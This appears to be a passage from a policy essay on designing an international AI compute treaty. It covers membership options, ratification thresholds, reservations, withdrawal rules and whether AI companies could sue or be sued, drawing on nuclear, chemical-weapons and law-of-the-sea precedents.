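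The US government has opposed new institutions. In September a White House official said it would press the G20 not to create any AI oversight bodies (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). But it is willing to talk to China. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, led a first AI dialogue in September and agreed to set up a channel for reporting major incidents (聯合新聞網, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*).

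President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and their governments described the result differently. Bessent said the two had agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions. China's state news agency quoted Xi on keeping AI under human control, but that remark did not mention the military, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump promised "joint guardrails, the two of us" the next day but gave no details.

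The two governments scheduled another round of the dialogue for 27 November, but it is unclear whether they held it. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

China's foreign ministry wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, but is also willing to continue talks with Washington (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). A bilateral deal is therefore the only arrangement both governments publicly support, and neither has suggested letting a tribunal interpret it.

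### Four possible memberships

The American foreign-policy scholars Ivo Daalder and James Lindsay proposed a "concert of democracies" in 2007, before the current debate about AI. In a 2024 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that democracies should use their control of the chip supply to secure a lead in AI, then share the benefits with countries that supported them. Scher and colleagues would start with the United States and China. Stubb and Støre have assembled something close to a coalition of middle powers, although they hope everyone will join. Guterres wants a framework for all states.

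The shares below use The Korea Times' rough figures of 75 per cent for the United States, 15 for China and 5 for the European Union, which leave about 5 for everyone else.

| Membership | Share of world AI compute | Important absentees | A dispute with an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracies only | 80 to 85 per cent | China | Members can withhold chips but cannot take China to the court |
| The United States and China first | About 90 per cent | The Netherlands and Taiwan, which dominate parts of the chip supply | The two governments decide how to treat it |
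| Middle powers first | At most 10 per cent | The United States and China | Members can restrict foreign companies' access to their markets |
| All states | Nearly 100 per cent | Taiwan, unless it gets a special status | Arises only with states that refuse to ratify |

These figures come from an opinion article and do not show whose law applies to a chip. An American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates could count towards either country. This ambiguity may matter less in future, since Trump said in November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad.

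A body of democracies would cover most of the world's compute but could not enforce a limit on training, because China would be outside it. If China has 15 per cent of the roughly 20 million leading AI chips, it has about 3 million, and 16 chips are enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. The members would also need someone to decide which countries were democratic. Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates, which backed the September statement, would probably fail any serious test. A government that lost its membership after a disputed election would also lose access to the court, perhaps in the middle of a case.

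Starting with the United States and China would bring in the states that matter most for a training limit. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons began similarly, with identical drafts that the United States and the Soviet Union presented to a disarmament conference in 1967. Before the treaty opened for signature the next year, other governments won changes, including a promise by the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament. France and China still stayed out until 1992. The two founders of a compute treaty could wait longer than smaller countries because they already have the chips. Other governments should therefore bargain for a tribunal before they join, while the founders still want their signatures.

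Middle powers have less compute, but they have some influence over the supply, because ASML's lithography machines come from the Netherlands, and they have customers that developers want to reach. President Emmanuel Macron of France has argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call before they can enter a market. A middle-power treaty could also require companies to accept its court. If an American developer lied to European inspectors, the judges could suspend its sales in member countries, but they could not order it to stop a training run in Texas.

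The International Criminal Court already takes this approach. It can try citizens of the United States, China and Russia, which are not members, for crimes committed in a member's territory. In 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on several of the court's judges over cases involving American and Israeli citizens. A court that restricted sales by American AI companies could expect similar sanctions, which would put pressure on judges with bank accounts or families in the United States.

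If every state belonged, no company could escape the rules by moving, but universal negotiations are slow. The Indian Express notes that UN experts first met to discuss rules for cyberspace in 2004 and agreed on 11 norms in 2015, and that the norms are still voluntary. Taiwan's chip industry is also too important to leave out, but China would oppose treating Taiwan as a state. The WTO solved the same problem by admitting Taiwan as a "separate customs territory" in 2002, weeks after China joined. A compute treaty could do the same if Beijing agreed.

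Which states need to belong at the start depends on the dispute. Only a treaty that includes the United States and China can settle disputes over the training limit, but middle powers could begin now with disputes over incident reports, inspections at home and sales to one another. They should let other states join later on the same terms, so that their rulings can develop into the law of a larger treaty.

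### Ratification and entry into force

Signing a treaty usually only shows that a government intends to join. The treaty binds the government once it ratifies, normally after domestic approval. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators voting must consent to a treaty. China's legislature is unlikely to reject an agreement that Xi has made, so the US Senate is the greater obstacle. A US president can bypass the Senate by making an executive agreement alone, but the next president could end it just as easily.

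The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 shows the risk of requiring particular states to ratify. It has not taken effect because 44 named states must ratify it first, all of which had nuclear reactors and took part in the final negotiations. The negotiators wanted to include every country that might build a bomb. India objected to being on the list and never signed, and neither did Pakistan or North Korea. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed but did not ratify, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

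Each state whose ratification is required can prevent a treaty from entering into force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires ratification by 44 named states. If each had a 98 per cent chance of ratifying, and decided independently, the chance that all would ratify would be only about 41 per cent. With only two required states, it would be 96 per cent. The treaty's supporters have built a worldwide network of monitoring stations, which has detected North Korea's tests, but they cannot send inspectors to a suspected site until the treaty is in force.

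The Chemical Weapons Convention required 65 ratifications but did not specify which states had to ratify. When Hungary became the 65th state to do so in October 1996, the convention was set to take effect six months later whether or not the United States had joined. States that had not joined would have had no say in setting up the new organisation and would have faced limits on trade in certain chemicals, so American chemical companies lobbied for ratification. The Senate agreed five days before the convention was due to take effect.

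Some drafters may prefer to count compute instead of countries. To take effect, the Paris climate agreement needed 55 parties that together produced at least 55 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. Compute is far more concentrated than emissions. On the figures in The Korea Times, the United States has 75 per cent of it, so any threshold above 25 per cent would give Washington a veto. China has 15 per cent, so any threshold above 85 per cent would give it one too.

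A treaty could avoid this by starting in two stages. The court and the reporting duties could take effect after perhaps 20 ratifications, and the cap on training only when both the United States and China had joined. Either country could then delay the cap, which would achieve little without them, but could not stop the court from opening.

### Reservations

A state may try to join with a reservation, which is a declaration that part of the treaty will not apply to it. International law allows this unless the treaty forbids it or the reservation would defeat the treaty's purpose. If a compute treaty had no clear rule on reservations, a government could ratify it but exclude every data centre its army uses. Other parties would object, and a tribunal might have to decide whether the exclusion was valid before hearing anything else.

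The Chemical Weapons Convention bans reservations to its main articles, but in 1998 the US Congress passed a law with much the same effect as reservations. The law lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country. A compute treaty should ban reservations to the training limit and the inspection rules, and require each state to submit its domestic laws for review before its membership takes effect. A government that needed an exception for military secrets could then negotiate it openly.

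### Leaving

A state may leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice on 12 March 1993, after the dispute over undeclared plutonium, and suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was ending the suspension and would leave the treaty the next day, because it had already served the rest of its notice. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

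Many governments doubted that North Korea could count its earlier notice period toward its withdrawal, but the treaty names no court that could decide the question. The other parties have never formally agreed on whether North Korea is still a member. No one could make it give up the nuclear technology it had acquired as a member, either.

Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice of withdrawal. This is much better for a compute treaty, because the departing state would remain bound during that time and the others could find out what it wanted. But the state could spend the year preparing. If it had 100,000 H100s in monitored data centres, it could pass 10²⁴ FLOP about three hours after its membership ended.

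Drafters could close the loophole North Korea used by making the notice period start again whenever a state suspends its withdrawal. They could also require a departing state to return or seal chips it bought under the treaty, and let the tribunal decide whether it had done so. Governments would object more to the second rule, since they would have paid for the chips. A buy-back at a price set in the treaty might make that rule acceptable.

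The draft also weakens the right to leave, because it would let other parties attack a former member that seemed about to build superintelligence. Kant wanted members to be able to dissolve their union freely, but a state that expected air strikes if it left would hardly be free to go. Membership would therefore depend partly on the threat of force, which Kant tried to exclude.

### Should AI companies be able to sue and be sued?

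Only states can bring cases to the International Court of Justice, but companies carry out most large training runs and hold most of the evidence. The Seabed Disputes Chamber, a group of 11 judges within the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, is a useful model. A company that wants to explore the deep seabed for minerals needs a member state to sponsor it and a contract with the International Seabed Authority. The chamber hears disputes between states, between a state and the authority, and between the authority and its contractors.

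A company can sue if the authority breaks a contract or wrongly refuses one, and the authority can sue the company. The chamber's judges may check whether the authority exceeded its powers, but they may not replace its judgment with their own or strike down its regulations. Member states must enforce the chamber's decisions the same way they enforce decisions of their own highest court.

Under a compute treaty, a laboratory could sign a similar contract whenever it applied for permission to train a large model. The French hospital in the earlier example, whose training run an American inspector refused, could sue the technical body without waiting for France to begin a dispute with the United States. The judges would decide whether the treaty allowed a refusal for the inspector's reason, but not whether the medicine was worth the risk. If the hospital received permission and then reported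 a false total, the technical body could sue it.

Some companies have been willing to make promises alongside governments. Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral signed the Paris Call, but Google and Meta did not (BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*). On 3 December 2026, companies that had signed a separate accord with the White House agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the month (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). That accord is voluntary and has no formal enforcement mechanism (Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026)). Accepting a court that could fine them would be a much bigger step, and most companies would probably do so only in return for permits, chips or customers.

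A contract would not cover a company that trained in secret without applying for permission, so the state where it operated would have to be responsible. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber advised that a sponsoring state must pass suitable laws and supervise its contractors, but is not automatically liable when one of them breaks the rules. The judges acknowledged that this could leave some damage uncompensated. They also held rich and poor countries to the same standard of supervision, because otherwise companies would register wherever supervision was weakest. AI laboratories would be tempted to do the same.

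A contract between a laboratory and the technical body would also not help outsiders whom the laboratory harmed. At the November summit, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said an AI company should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank. The bank could sue in Barbados, but the company might have no property there to seize. The treaty could require every member's courts to enforce such judgments, so that the bank could collect from the company's assets in other member states.

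Allowing companies to sue has drawbacks too. A rich developer could challenge every inspection to gain time, so safety orders would have to stay in force during a case. Governments might also turn against a tribunal where foreign companies could sue them, as southern African leaders did when farmers sued Zimbabwe. Limiting company claims to the technical body would reduce that risk, and states could still sue each other.

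The Seabed Disputes Chamber offers little experience to draw on, because it had decided no contested case by 2025. That year, The Metals Company, a Canadian firm whose subsidiaries held exploration contracts through Nauru and Tonga, applied for an American mining permit instead. The United States has never joined the law of the sea convention and has its own law on deep-sea mining. If it also stayed outside a compute treaty, AI companies could avoid the treaty by operating under American law, and most of the leading ones are already based there.
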